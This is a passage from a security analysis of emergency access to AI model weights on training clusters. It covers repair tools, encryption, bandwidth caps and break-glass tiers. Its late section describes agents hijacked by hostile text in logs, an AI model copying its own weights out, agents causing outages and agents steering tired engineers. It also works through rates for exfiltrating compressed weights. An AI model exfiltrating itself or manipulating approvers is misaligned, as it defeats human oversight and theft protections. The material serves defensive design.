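Administrator rights on one server may expose only a few shards of the weights. But engineers who maintain thousands of servers usually use tools that can run a command on all of them, and a person with such a tool can collect every shard. A company's approval rules should therefore count administrator rights on training servers as access to weights. The rules can be different for an account that only reads temperatures and error codes.

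### Microsoft's stolen signing key

A case at Microsoft shows how a secret might leave a well-protected system during repair work. In 2023 a China-based hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge sign-in tokens and read customers' email. Microsoft had kept its keys in an isolated production environment, with background checks, hardware sign-in devices and just-in-time access for staff.

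Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) describes how hackers may have obtained the company's signing key. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing error prevented this. Staff believed the dump was harmless and moved it to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network. The hackers later took over an engineer's account that could reach this environment. Microsoft could call this only the most probable route because it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

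In March 2024 Microsoft corrected its 2023 account, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The timing error had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft still thought it most likely that operational errors had let key material out of the signing environment and that the hackers had used the engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment. The crash dump is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation, and writers who present it as established are relying on the earlier account.

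Even as a hypothesis, the crash-dump explanation applies closely to training clusters. A key should never be in a crash dump, but a full GPU dump from a training run contains weights unless someone has excluded them. By Microsoft's original account, its scanning tools also failed to detect the key in the debugging environment. A tool that searches for passwords and keys would probably miss a shard of a model too. The size of the weights helps somewhat, because a transfer of many gigabytes is easier to notice than a key that fits on one line.

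Microsoft now forbids staff to take such dumps out of the production environment. An AI company could do the same and have engineers analyse dumps on a machine inside the cluster. This would be less convenient, but a stolen office account would no longer be enough to reach the dumps.

### How often clusters fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built the Llama 3 models, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about eight a day, and roughly 78% of these had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the rest.

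The table compares these figures with newer ones. Both ByteDance runs used 9,600 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues give the daily rate for Meta's newer run as 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, so the table's figure assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Training run or cluster | GPUs | Period | Unplanned interruptions | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | about 16,000 | 54 days | 419 | 7.8 |
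| ByteDance, first model, Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | three months | 155 | 1.7 |
| ByteDance, second model, Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | one month | 94 | 3.1 |
| Meta, newer run, Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | not given | 678 | about 9 |
| Lablup | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 0.3 |

Meta's newer run had twice as many GPUs as the Llama 3 run but failed only slightly more often, so reliability per machine seems to have improved. Larger clusters will still fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. Scaling up the rate from their 32,000-GPU run would give about 29 a day, and they do not explain the difference. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate between the two. If each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will lose its first one in about 26 minutes.

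Automation fixes most of these failures without anyone needing to understand them. In 19 large ByteDance runs, the software resolved 33% of failures by removing a server that its checks had flagged, 23% by trying again, and 9% by going back to an earlier version of the training code. Lablup found that automatic retries got training going again in four of 12 cases, or 33%, compared with 12.5% for manual recovery. This is weak evidence that software is better, because there were few cases and people may have had the harder ones.

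If a company required an override for every unexpected interruption, it would have about eight a day at the Llama 3 rate, or more than 2,800 a year. At 80 interruptions a day, it would have about 29,000 a year. Overrides would become routine, as they did in Norwegian hospitals. If the company required one only for failures that need significant manual work, it would have about 20 a year at the Llama 3 rate, and many of those failures would not involve the weights.

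### What access each repair needs

These failure studies do not record who had access to weights during a repair, so the minimum access levels in the table are inferences from how each repair works.

| Incident | Must a person read weights? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a server | No | Automatic removal and a spare server |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | No | A fixed tool that loads the checkpoint |
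| Debugging corrupted values | Rarely, and then only a few numbers | Fixed tests and a tool that reports unusual values |
| Restoring storage | No, if the files are encrypted | Tools that move or repair encrypted data |
| Restoring encryption keys | No, if a device holds the keys | A device that uses keys without revealing them |
| Investigating an intruder | Rarely | Logs, and a tool that checks files for changes |

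**Replacing a server.** When ByteRobust removes a faulty server, it wakes a standby server, which loads the missing shards. The engineer on call doesn't have to do anything to the weights. The risk comes afterwards, when a technician takes the broken server away with checkpoint data still on its disk. The company can normally erase the disk first, but Salpekar and colleagues describe a fault that left some of Meta's disks in read-only mode, which prevents overwriting. Unless the data is encrypted, the company would have to destroy such a disk instead of returning it to the manufacturer.

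Restarting from a checkpoint requires the training job to read the whole checkpoint, but the engineer only has to choose which one. A fixed tool can list the checkpoints and start the approved training program with the one the engineer selects, without showing the engineer the checkpoint's contents.

This works only if the engineer can't change the program. Code changes are common during training. ByteDance's second model had 31 restarts in a month to change code or data, and some urgent fixes stop the run immediately. A few added lines could make the job copy the weights somewhere else. Anyone allowed to run unreviewed code in the training job therefore has access to the weights, even if they have never opened a checkpoint. Returning to an earlier version is much safer than writing a new fix at night, because a colleague will already have reviewed the old code.

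Sometimes a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. This kind of failure is the most likely to make an engineer want to look at the weights. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, notes that Meta attributed six interruptions during Llama 3 training to them, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

Most of the tests used in repairing a training cluster don't require access to the model's weights. When ByteRobust finds an impossible value in a run, it has each server load a small reference model with predefined weights, instead of the model being trained, and perform one training step on the same input. A server that gets a different result from the others is faulty.

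If that fails, ByteRobust can repeat a smaller version of the training job on groups of servers. Suppose there are 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust divides them into six groups of four by number (0–3, 4–7 and so on) and finds that the group 12–15 goes wrong. It then forms six new groups by taking every sixth server, and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 goes wrong. Server 13 is the only one in both groups. Wan and colleagues needed this method for only 1.23% of failures. A person can start it and read the result without seeing any weights.

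Diagnosing one of Meta's cases did depend on particular weights. Out of 2 trillion weights, 32 consecutive values had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Staff worked out which server had held them and found the fault. They needed only the position and size of the jump, which a tool with a fixed function could have reported. If that tool printed at most 1,000 values per run, a thief would have to run it 2 billion times to copy the model. A debugger that lets the engineer read any part of memory has no such limit.

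Corrupted values are also a poor reason to skip the second approver. Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. That is enough time to get a colleague's approval, and the company can pause the run or move it to other servers in the meantime.

Engineers can repair storage without being able to read the model weights. Across ByteDance's whole platform, which ran 778,135 training jobs of all sizes in three months, about 9% of incidents involved disk space or other storage problems. Engineers fix these by moving files, replacing disks and reconnecting servers, which they can do while the files are encrypted. If the files are unencrypted, any storage engineer who can copy them can steal the weights.

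Performance data is often enough to find the cause of a problem. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared when about 60 servers worked together but not in tests with two to four. Five organisations, including the storage supplier, diagnosed it by sharing measurements from the cluster. Sharing measurements with an outside supplier is much safer than giving it an administrator account.

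**Restoring encryption keys.** When checkpoints are encrypted, an engineer who receives a key as a string of characters can copy it and later decrypt every checkpoint it protects. The company can avoid this by keeping keys in a hardware device that decrypts data for approved servers and never reveals the key. In an outage, the engineer can then restore the device using ordinary administrator rights over its power and network.

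If the device is destroyed, the company needs a backup of its keys. Restoring that backup is close to releasing the weights, so it should require several people, each holding part of it. It may be less urgent while the training run is still going, because the run's GPUs hold a current copy of the weights and can save a new checkpoint encrypted with a new key. The old key becomes essential only if the run has stopped too.

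To investigate an intruder, staff mainly need records of who signed in, what commands they ran and where data went. If they suspect that someone has altered a checkpoint, a fixed tool can calculate the file's digital fingerprint and compare it with the one recorded when the job saved it. The most urgent step, cutting the cluster off from outside networks, requires no access to weights.

The exception is malicious software that exists only in a server's memory. To study it, investigators may have to copy that memory, and on a system like ByteRobust the copy will contain shards of recent checkpoints. They should keep the copy inside the cluster, as they would a crash dump. They also can't assume that an approval sent through the usual system is genuine, because the intruder may control the approver's account. A phone call with an approver whose voice they know takes longer but is harder to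 fake, and a meeting in person is better still.

### What encrypted checkpoints change

Encrypting checkpoints is already practical. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents an encrypted file format for model weights that works with existing software. In tests on six models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, it slowed loading and saving only moderately. However, it is meant to protect models during distribution, and the tested models are far smaller than the largest ones in training, so the slowdown may be different for frequent checkpoints of a very large model.

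*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design for training models on a different type of AI chip. The chips encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves them and, when loading it, check that nobody has altered or replaced it. They use a new key each time training resumes, so a thief who obtains one key can decrypt only the checkpoints from one stretch of training. This may not help much if that stretch includes the finished model.

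Encryption of this kind protects weights from people who handle storage, but not from an administrator of a server that has decrypted a checkpoint to train on it. Protecting the weights from that administrator requires hardware that keeps them secret while using them.

### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing is the general name for hardware that does this. The training job runs in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the server's own operating system never has. The GPU joins the protected area, and the virtual machine and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. Before anyone sends the machine a secret, the hardware can sign a statement of what software the machine started with, a process called attestation. A key device could then release checkpoint keys only to machines running the approved training program.

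The main benefit of confidential computing for repairs is that technicians can maintain a machine without being able to read what is on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, explains that the protection covers secrecy and tampering but not availability, so someone who controls the server can still shut it down. A saboteur could abuse that control, but it also lets a technician restart or replace a broken machine without gaining access to the weights.

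Anyone with administrator rights inside the protected virtual machine can still read the weights. Confidential computing can therefore keep out a cloud provider's staff or a company's own hardware team, but it does little against a member of the training team who can sign in to the protected machine or change its software. Gu and colleagues note that breaking into the virtual machine also undermines the protection of the GPU, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the Intel and AMD technology that the virtual machine relies on.

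Whether repair requires access to the weights also depends on the GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast links between GPUs, while the next generation encrypts both. Encrypting the links matters for training because GPUs constantly exchange gradients over them. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes these exchanges as larger and more frequent than the transfers between processor and GPU measured in earlier studies.

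Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a single server with eight newer B200 GPUs. Confidential training took about 10% to 13% longer than ordinary training in the recommended number format, and 24% longer in a more compact one. Their company, Confidential.ai, has an interest in showing that the slowdown is tolerable, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off and reported the unfavourable 24% figure too.

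Results from one server may not hold for a cluster, however. Large training runs normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through each server's main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect between servers, but they found that the encrypted path to a GPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second. Lablup's cluster has one network port per GPU, and each port can carry 50 gigabytes a second. At those rates, confidential mode could cut the speed between servers to about a fifth, which few companies would accept for a large run.

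Newer hardware may remove some of these limits. NVIDIA states that its Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported on its production for launch in autumn 2026. A run on 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 racks and a protected way to connect them. Asad and Grunseid point to an emerging standard that would bring network cards into the protected area and end the detour, but their hardware does not yet support it.

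Confidential computing could create a new kind of emergency request. It turns off the tools that show in detail what a GPU is doing, because they could leak protected data. An engineer with a slow or stuck run may ask to turn on the GPU's debug mode or to run without the protection for an hour. This should require the same approval as a request to read the weights. If the key device does not release keys to an unprotected machine, the engineer can still test the machine with a reference model, as ByteRobust does.

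### Published rules for access to weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for AI developers. A summary of the report by Irregular, a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways for attackers, from opportunistic criminals to governments, to target weights. RAND highlighted some steps developers could take at once, including setting up programmes against insider threats and authorising fewer people to access weights.

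A company can limit who is able to read model weights and still have someone available in an outage if most repairs go through fixed tools. The people who run those tools don't need to read weights, and neither do the people who approve requests, so a company can have six approvers without letting any of them open a checkpoint.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the knowledge of how to build AI models, with 44 attack methods and five levels of its own. The report contrasts this knowledge with weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers. That is a fair description of a finished model, but during training, parts of the model are on thousands of servers, and ByteRobust's local backups spread them further. Rules written for a central store are therefore difficult to apply during training.

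In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic said that an employee who needs access to weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments where it stores weights, and expects eventually to set the limit so low that it would be very hard for a thief to copy a model before somebody noticed.

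This is just-in-time access with two-person approval, a good rule for ordinary circumstances. The description does not cover what happens if the second person is unavailable, or whether administrator rights on a training server count as access to weights. If they do not, the rule does not apply to many of the people who carry out repairs. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its future work, so some exceptions existed in 2025, but the report does not specify whether any were for emergencies.

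The ASL-3 standard also excludes the risk from "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. An on-call engineer who can request emergency access to a training server fits that definition. Two-party control still makes theft harder for that engineer, but Anthropic did not claim that the standard as a whole would stop them.

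Anthropic has since reorganised its policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has separate chapters on risk reports and a safety roadmap and moves the ASL levels to an appendix. In the roadmap, Anthropic lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among its main security goals. The 2025 report is therefore evidence of how one developer controlled access at that time, and the details may have changed.

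## How can an emergency route to model weights stay closed at other times?

Anthropic's published rule for access to weights doesn't cover what happens if the second person doesn't answer. One possible design would let a single engineer stop or repair almost anything in an emergency, but let nobody read or copy weights alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have published practices that resemble parts of this design, but no AI developer appears to have published a full emergency procedure for its weights.

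### Four ways a route becomes permanent

An override that is used often can become standing access, as in the Norwegian hospitals. The remedy is to build an ordinary tool for each recurring task, such as clearing a stuck queue on a storage server. This takes engineering time, and a carelessly written tool can give its users more access than the override did.

Access can also stay open because nobody closes it. Bistolfi and colleagues describe a configuration mistake that left Toyota data open to the public for nearly ten years. Although this was not an emergency route, it shows how long an opening can last if closing it depends on somebody noticing. Automatic expiry addresses this, though it occasionally interrupts a long repair.

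Temporary access can also take longer to expire than it appears to. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that issues temporary credentials for changing infrastructure. Its credentials last 60 seconds for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of computers, but at least 900 seconds for Amazon's cloud. A company that cancels someone's access to Amazon's cloud may have to wait 15 minutes for the last credential to stop working.

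Ending an emergency session does not undo what the engineer did during it. In an hour at a command line, an engineer can create a new account, schedule a program to run next week, copy a key, or save a checkpoint to a forgotten disk. After the session, the company should rebuild the machine from a clean copy of its software, replace every key the engineer could have read, and search for stray copies of the weights. Rebuilding takes the machine out of service for a while, and replacing keys may require re-encrypting many checkpoints.

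The hardest case is an insider who causes the outage that justifies the override. Checking the evidence, as Muslim and Grégoire propose for hospitals, doesn't help because the outage is real. A partial remedy is to check the record of recent changes and bar anyone who altered the failing system in the past day from using the override alone. They could still advise a colleague.

This rule has a drawback, because the person who made the last change is often the one who best understands the failure. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage on 11 December 2024. At 3:12 p.m. OpenAI deployed a new monitoring service that overloaded the servers controlling most of its large clusters. Engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, but they could not remove the service because the command had to go through the overloaded servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last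 at 7:38. Several teams were working that afternoon, so somebody else could probably have typed the commands, but at 3 a.m. the engineer who made the change may be the only one awake.

An insider can also evade the rule by setting a fault to occur later or by using a colleague's account. It is safer to ensure that no outage, even a genuine one, lets one person read the weights, so that a thief gains nothing from an emergency.

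### Four tiers of emergency access

The proposal groups emergency actions by how much of the weights they could expose. In the table, a shell is a command line where an engineer can type any instruction.

| Tier | What it allows | Who may use it in an emergency | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halting a job or disconnecting the cluster | Anyone on call, alone | Reconnecting takes two people |
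| Repair | Running fixed tools that never show weights | One engineer, if no approver answers | One hour, with an immediate alert |
| Shell | Typing any command on a machine that holds weights | Two people, both watching the session | One hour, after which the company rebuilds the machine |
| Export | Copying readable weights out of the protected system | Several people, each holding part of a key | No emergency override |

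Stopping should be easy because it exposes nothing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, gives an example in its description of how the company handles its most advanced models from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

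OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out the order. When monitoring software finds a problem, it sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to a cache of earlier permission checks, which OpenAI is trying to speed up. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it is working again.

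Control Room stops a model from producing output, but a person can copy a checkpoint without running the model. The useful control against theft is disconnecting the cluster from outside networks. A company needs both controls, and both should work when the ordinary sign-in system is down.

If a run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a saboteur who stops it wastes up to half an hour of training plus the time to restart. A system that refuses everything when it fails, like Control Room, also lets an insider halt all research by breaking it. Managers would then feel pressure to run jobs without it. The company should decide beforehand that nobody can approve doing so alone.

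The repair tier covers the tools described in the previous section, such as those that restart servers or move encrypted files. One engineer may use them alone when nobody answers, because a mistake there wastes time but reveals no weights. The tools need testing together as well as one at a time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to withstand the most capable governments. It points out that current AI chips can't prevent an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to get data out. Repair tools might allow the same kind of attack if one can write weights into a log and another can send logs to a supplier.

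After its 2024 outage, OpenAI promised break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach the control servers "in any circumstances". That makes sense for keeping a service running, but it is too much access for one person on a cluster that holds weights, because anyone who controls those servers can usually start a program on any machine. OpenAI's engineers needed much less access to fix the outage. They regained control by shrinking the clusters, blocking some requests and adding more control servers, and then removed the faulty service. A company could build fixed tools for each of these steps and reserve some capacity on the control servers so that the tools work under heavy load.

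Some faults can't be fixed with any available tool, and an engineer will need a shell. The second person should watch the whole session and be able to end it, since someone who only approves the request can't see what the engineer does next. Thiergart and colleagues set stricter rules than this. They ban interactive coding environments wherever software can read the most sensitive models, and require testing and a digital signature for all code that runs there. A company that expects attacks by a government may have to do the same and go without an emergency shell.

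An engineer working alone can also remove the weights from the server first. A fixed tool can stop the job on that server, clear its memory and delete the key to its local disk. The server then holds nothing readable, so one person can safely open a shell on it. Clearing the memory may destroy evidence of what went wrong, so this would be a bad choice if an intruder might have caused the fault.

No one person should be able to export weights, even in an emergency. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want two people to authorise operations on weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, and suggest enforcing this by splitting cryptographic keys. NIST's caution about two-person rules in emergencies hardly applies here, because it is hard to think of an accident that copying a model elsewhere would prevent.

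### How much can leave in a session?

Even two people watching a shell may miss a theft, so the company also needs a limit on how fast data can leave the cluster. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument, which is that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. For a connection that carries *R* bits a second for *T* seconds, and a model of *M* bytes, the largest share of the model that can leave is:

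```
share = R × T / (8 × M)
```

The 8 converts bytes to bits. The table shows the results for a 1-terabyte model. The last column is for a thief who first compresses the model to 62.5 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Most that can leave in four hours | Time to copy a compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | The whole model | 8 minutes |
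| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 180 GB, or 18% | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 18 GB, or 1.8% | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1.8 GB, or 0.18% | 5.8 days |

At 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy less than 2% of the model in a four-hour session. A partial copy that small is probably of little use.

Compression makes the bandwidth limit much less effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that thieves could probably compress a model to about one bit per weight if they were willing to retrain it afterwards. A 1-terabyte model stored at two bytes per weight has 500 billion weights, so the compressed copy would take up 62.5 gigabytes, a sixteenth of the original size. A four-hour session at 10 megabits per second could then carry 29% of the copy,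 and four sessions could carry all of it. To bring the share per session back to 1.8%, the company would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 megabits per second.

Even without compression, 56 sessions of 18 gigabytes each would be enough to send out the whole model. The company should therefore also cap the total sent through all emergency routes over a longer period, for example at 18 gigabytes in any 30 days. The speed limit must also apply to the cluster's whole outside connection. If each of 100 servers had its own allowance of 10 megabits per second, together they could send a gigabit per second, which is enough to transfer the model in 2.2 hours.

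A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. To guard against that, a company needs encrypted disks, searches at the door and a rule that nobody works alone near the machines. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected models. A network limit also does little to protect small secrets. An encryption key fits in a few dozen bytes and would pass through the slowest connection in the table almost instantly, although a thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

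Anthropic found that putting its own limits in place forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware so that it still holds if an attacker controls the software. During an outage, an engineer may ask to raise the limit to move data faster. That request should count as an export, because raising the limit removes the protection that makes the other emergency sessions tolerable.

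Tight limits on outgoing data can interfere with legitimate work. A cluster that serves customers has to send them answers, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing these, since text compresses much more readily than weights do. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests also checking that every message leaving the server matches an incoming request. A training cluster mostly needs to send out logs and measurements, so a low limit should interfere less there.

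### What if the last copy is about to disappear?

The strongest objection to the export rule is that losing a model can also be a disaster. Suppose the storage system is failing, it holds the only usable copy of a model that took months to train, and the other key holders can't be reached. One engineer could save the model by copying it to any disk that still works. The rule would forbid this, and the model would be lost to prevent a theft that nobody may be attempting. A company might reasonably prefer a small risk of theft to the certain loss of its most valuable asset.

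An engineer can save a copy of the weights without being able to read it. The company can prepare a second, equally well-protected system in advance, along with a tool that sends encrypted checkpoints only there. Lena could then run the tool alone at 3 a.m., because she chooses neither the destination nor the key. She would need the key holders only to export the checkpoints elsewhere.

The two systems need a fast link, which a thief could also use to steal the weights. At 10 megabits per second, rescuing 1 terabyte would take more than nine days. Thiergart and colleagues would not allow a direct network connection between two such systems, and want large transfers to go on encrypted disks with physical safeguards. Under that rule, the company would have to send a disk regularly and could lose any training it had done since the last one. A company that accepts a dedicated encrypted link would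 lose less but would have to guard both ends.

Splitting the key addresses the other half of the objection, that nobody may be available to unlock the copy later. A standard method divides a key into five pieces so that any three restore it and any two reveal nothing about it. If each holder had a 5% chance of losing their piece in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing three or more pieces would be about 0.12%. A single undivided key would have a 5% chance of loss. If each holder also had a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of finding three corrupt holders would be about one in 100,000. If each answered an urgent call with probability 0.7, at least three would answer 84% of the time. If fewer than three answer, unlocking can wait until morning, because the encrypted copy is already safe.

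Some risk of loss remains, since a fire could destroy both copies or a fault could damage the tool. Let *a* be the yearly chance that a one-person override would save a model that every other precaution had failed to save, and *b* the yearly chance of theft that the override adds. If *L* is the cost of losing the model and *T* the cost of its theft, the override is worth having only if:

```
a × L > b × T
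```

With a tested second copy, *a* might be one in 10,000. If theft is ten times as harmful as loss, *b* would have to be below one in 100,000, and no company can measure its staff's honesty that precisely. The company can also retrain a lost model, at great expense, but it can't take back a stolen one. The objection does hold against a company with no second copy, which should make one before it adopts the rule.

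### A storage failure with no second approver

The first walkthrough follows Lena through the kind of outage that began this subject. The company, its staff and the times are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:47 | A storage server fails and the training job stops. Monitoring pages Lena. |
| 02:56 | Lena signs in with a hardware key, opens an incident and asks for approval to restart the server. |
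| 03:00–03:15 | The system pages six approvers in random order, two every five minutes. Nobody answers. |
| 03:16 | Lena breaks the glass for the repair tier and enters the incident number. The security team and a manager outside her department get an alert. Her access covers this server's storage tools and ends at 04:16. |
| 03:24 | The restart fails. Lena runs a tool that moves the encrypted files to a spare server. |
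| 03:52 | The job restarts from a checkpoint it saved at 02:30. |
| 03:58 | Lena closes her access, and the system cancels the session's credentials. |
| 11:00 | Priya, from another team, reviews the override. |

The company loses 82 minutes of training, 65 because the machines are idle and 17 because the work done after the last checkpoint is lost. Waiting for approvers accounts for 15 of the 82 minutes. Lena never sees a key, so there is little to replace afterwards.

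Priya compares Lena's commands with the monitoring data and checks who had changed the server in the previous day. A colleague had installed a routine update, so nothing suggests that Lena staged the failure. Priya also asks why six people slept through their pages and finds that the paging service kept its contact list on the server that failed. The company moves the list and prints a copy. Given the earlier calculation about shared outages, this should do more to prevent another override than recruiting a seventh approver.

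Suppose instead that the tool had failed at 03:24 and Lena had needed a shell on the server. She could clear the weights from the server and continue alone, or leave it untouched until Omar woke at 06:30. Waiting would leave the machines idle for about three more hours. If the cluster has 16,000 chips and each costs $2 an hour, the delay would cost roughly $96,000. A company that values its model in the hundreds of millions of dollars should be willing to pay that a few times a year.

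### An intruder who may be one of the responders

An intrusion calls for the opposite response, because leaving the cluster cut off may be safest. At 02:10 on another night, a request for three old checkpoints comes from Omar's account while he is on holiday. Priya, on duty for the security team, gets the alert.

At 02:12 Priya disconnects the cluster from outside networks. The control checks her hardware key directly, so it works even if the intruder has taken over the sign-in system. She doesn't need to be sure there is an intruder, because the training job can continue inside the cluster and a false alarm does very little harm. The system alerts three people on different teams to what she has done. Even if Priya were the intruder, she could not reopen the connection alone.

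At 02:13 Priya cancels every outstanding approval at once. In a simple method that He and Yu describe, each approval carries the value a counter had when the approval was issued, and the system rejects any approval whose number is out of date. Raising the counter by one cancels them all, and in their tests this took effect within 5.2 seconds. Credentials already issued keep working until they expire, which is why she cut the connection first. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends strong identity checks on privileged users and rapid cancellation of their access.

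At 02:20 Priya phones Omar at a number on a printed list. He has not signed in for a week. Somebody has either stolen his credentials or learned to forge sign-ins, and Priya can't tell which. From now on the responders ignore any approval that arrives through the normal system, even one with a familiar name on it.

Two more responders reach the office by 03:10. Priya picked them at random from the on-call lists of different teams, because an intruder with a colleague's help would want to choose who investigates. Nobody works alone, and the records go to a machine that none of the three can alter. Two of them open the offline emergency account together, one holding its hardware key and the other its PIN. The account lets them rebuild the sign-in system but does not let them read weights. This limit matters because an insider could have faked the intrusion to get the safe opened.

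The responders first replace the keys that the sign-in system uses to confirm people's identities, then the administrators' credentials, and finally the credentials that let servers request checkpoint keys. If they began with the administrators' credentials, an intruder who could still forge sign-ins would collect the new ones. If the log shows that the intruder's server received any decrypted checkpoints, the responders also re-encrypt those checkpoints under new keys. This protects the copies still in the cluster but not any copies outside it.

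The limit on outgoing data lets them estimate the most that could have been taken. The suspicious session began at midnight, so at 10 megabits per second no more than 9.9 gigabytes could have left by 02:12. That is 1% of the uncompressed model, or 16% of a compressed copy. A counter on the outside connection may show that the true figure is lower.

At 09:00 two people who took no part in the response check the work and approve the reconnection. The emergency account goes back into the safe with a new PIN and a new key. Someone outside the security team does the review, since the three responders are still possible suspects. If the reviewer can't explain how the intruder got in, the cluster should stay disconnected.

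### May AI agents break the glass?

Companies increasingly let AI agents, programs built on language models, operate their infrastructure. A good starting point is the design by He and Yu, of OpenKedge.io, which keeps emergency credentials away from agents even though an agent could respond to an outage within seconds at any hour.

In He and Yu's system, an agent can only propose a change, such as opening a network port. A separate system examines the proposal and, if it is acceptable, signs a certificate for exactly that change. A program called the broker then checks that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, that it matches the request, and that the infrastructure has not changed in the meantime. The broker obtains a short-lived credential only after these checks pass, then makes the change and records it. In 1,000 trials of each of nine kinds of attack or fault, no improper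 change got through. However, He and Yu simulated the network and database failures, and the result holds only if the agent has no other way to access the infrastructure.

In He and Yu's system, a human operator signs an override request in an emergency. The broker checks the signature and the emergency policy, makes the change, raises an alert and adds a permanent entry to the log. He and Yu treat administrators as untrusted, because one might attempt a malicious override. But they mention only one operator's signature, which would not be enough for access to weights.

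The override also passes through the broker, which He and Yu acknowledge is a single point of failure. If the broker is down, the emergency route is down too, so a company using the design would still need an offline emergency account. Facebook and Google ran into the same circular dependency.

A more serious gap for model weights is that the guarantee covers only changes, so it does not cover reading a checkpoint. Agents in the design keep read-only access to gather evidence for their proposals. On a training cluster, the company would have to exclude checkpoints, memory and crash dumps from that access.

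Agents can reasonably act alone in the stop tier. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitoring models can already pause a job directly when they detect a serious risk. An agent that stops jobs too readily wastes computing time, and people will soon notice. Agents can also run repair tools through the normal approval process. Under this proposal, an agent could not break the glass in the repair tier, open a shell or take part in an export, and its agreement would never count as a second person's approval.

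Hostile text in a log or web page can hijack an agent. Two agents built on the same model may fall for the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. The weights may also be the agent's own. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems as an insider threat, although their draft does not yet include specific measures against it. An agent that maintains a cluster is also well placed to cause an outage there.

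An agent without credentials can still ask a person to use theirs. A tired engineer at 3 a.m. may sign whatever a well-written incident report recommends. The engineer should therefore see the report alongside raw monitoring data from a system the agent can't change. This will slow some repairs, but a company that has given its agents a stop button can usually tolerate the delay.

### Measuring whether the route is closed

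A company has to measure whether the emergency route is closed, because it can't tell from its written policy. In 2025 Anthropic planned to give more visibility to its measures of how promptly it resolved exceptions to its security controls, but it did not publish any figures. The measures suggested here are part of the proposal.

The first is the number of overrides each month, counted by tier and task. If overrides for repairs are rising, a tool is probably missing. A single shell session outside a drill deserves a full investigation. A count of zero means little unless a recent drill has shown that the route works.

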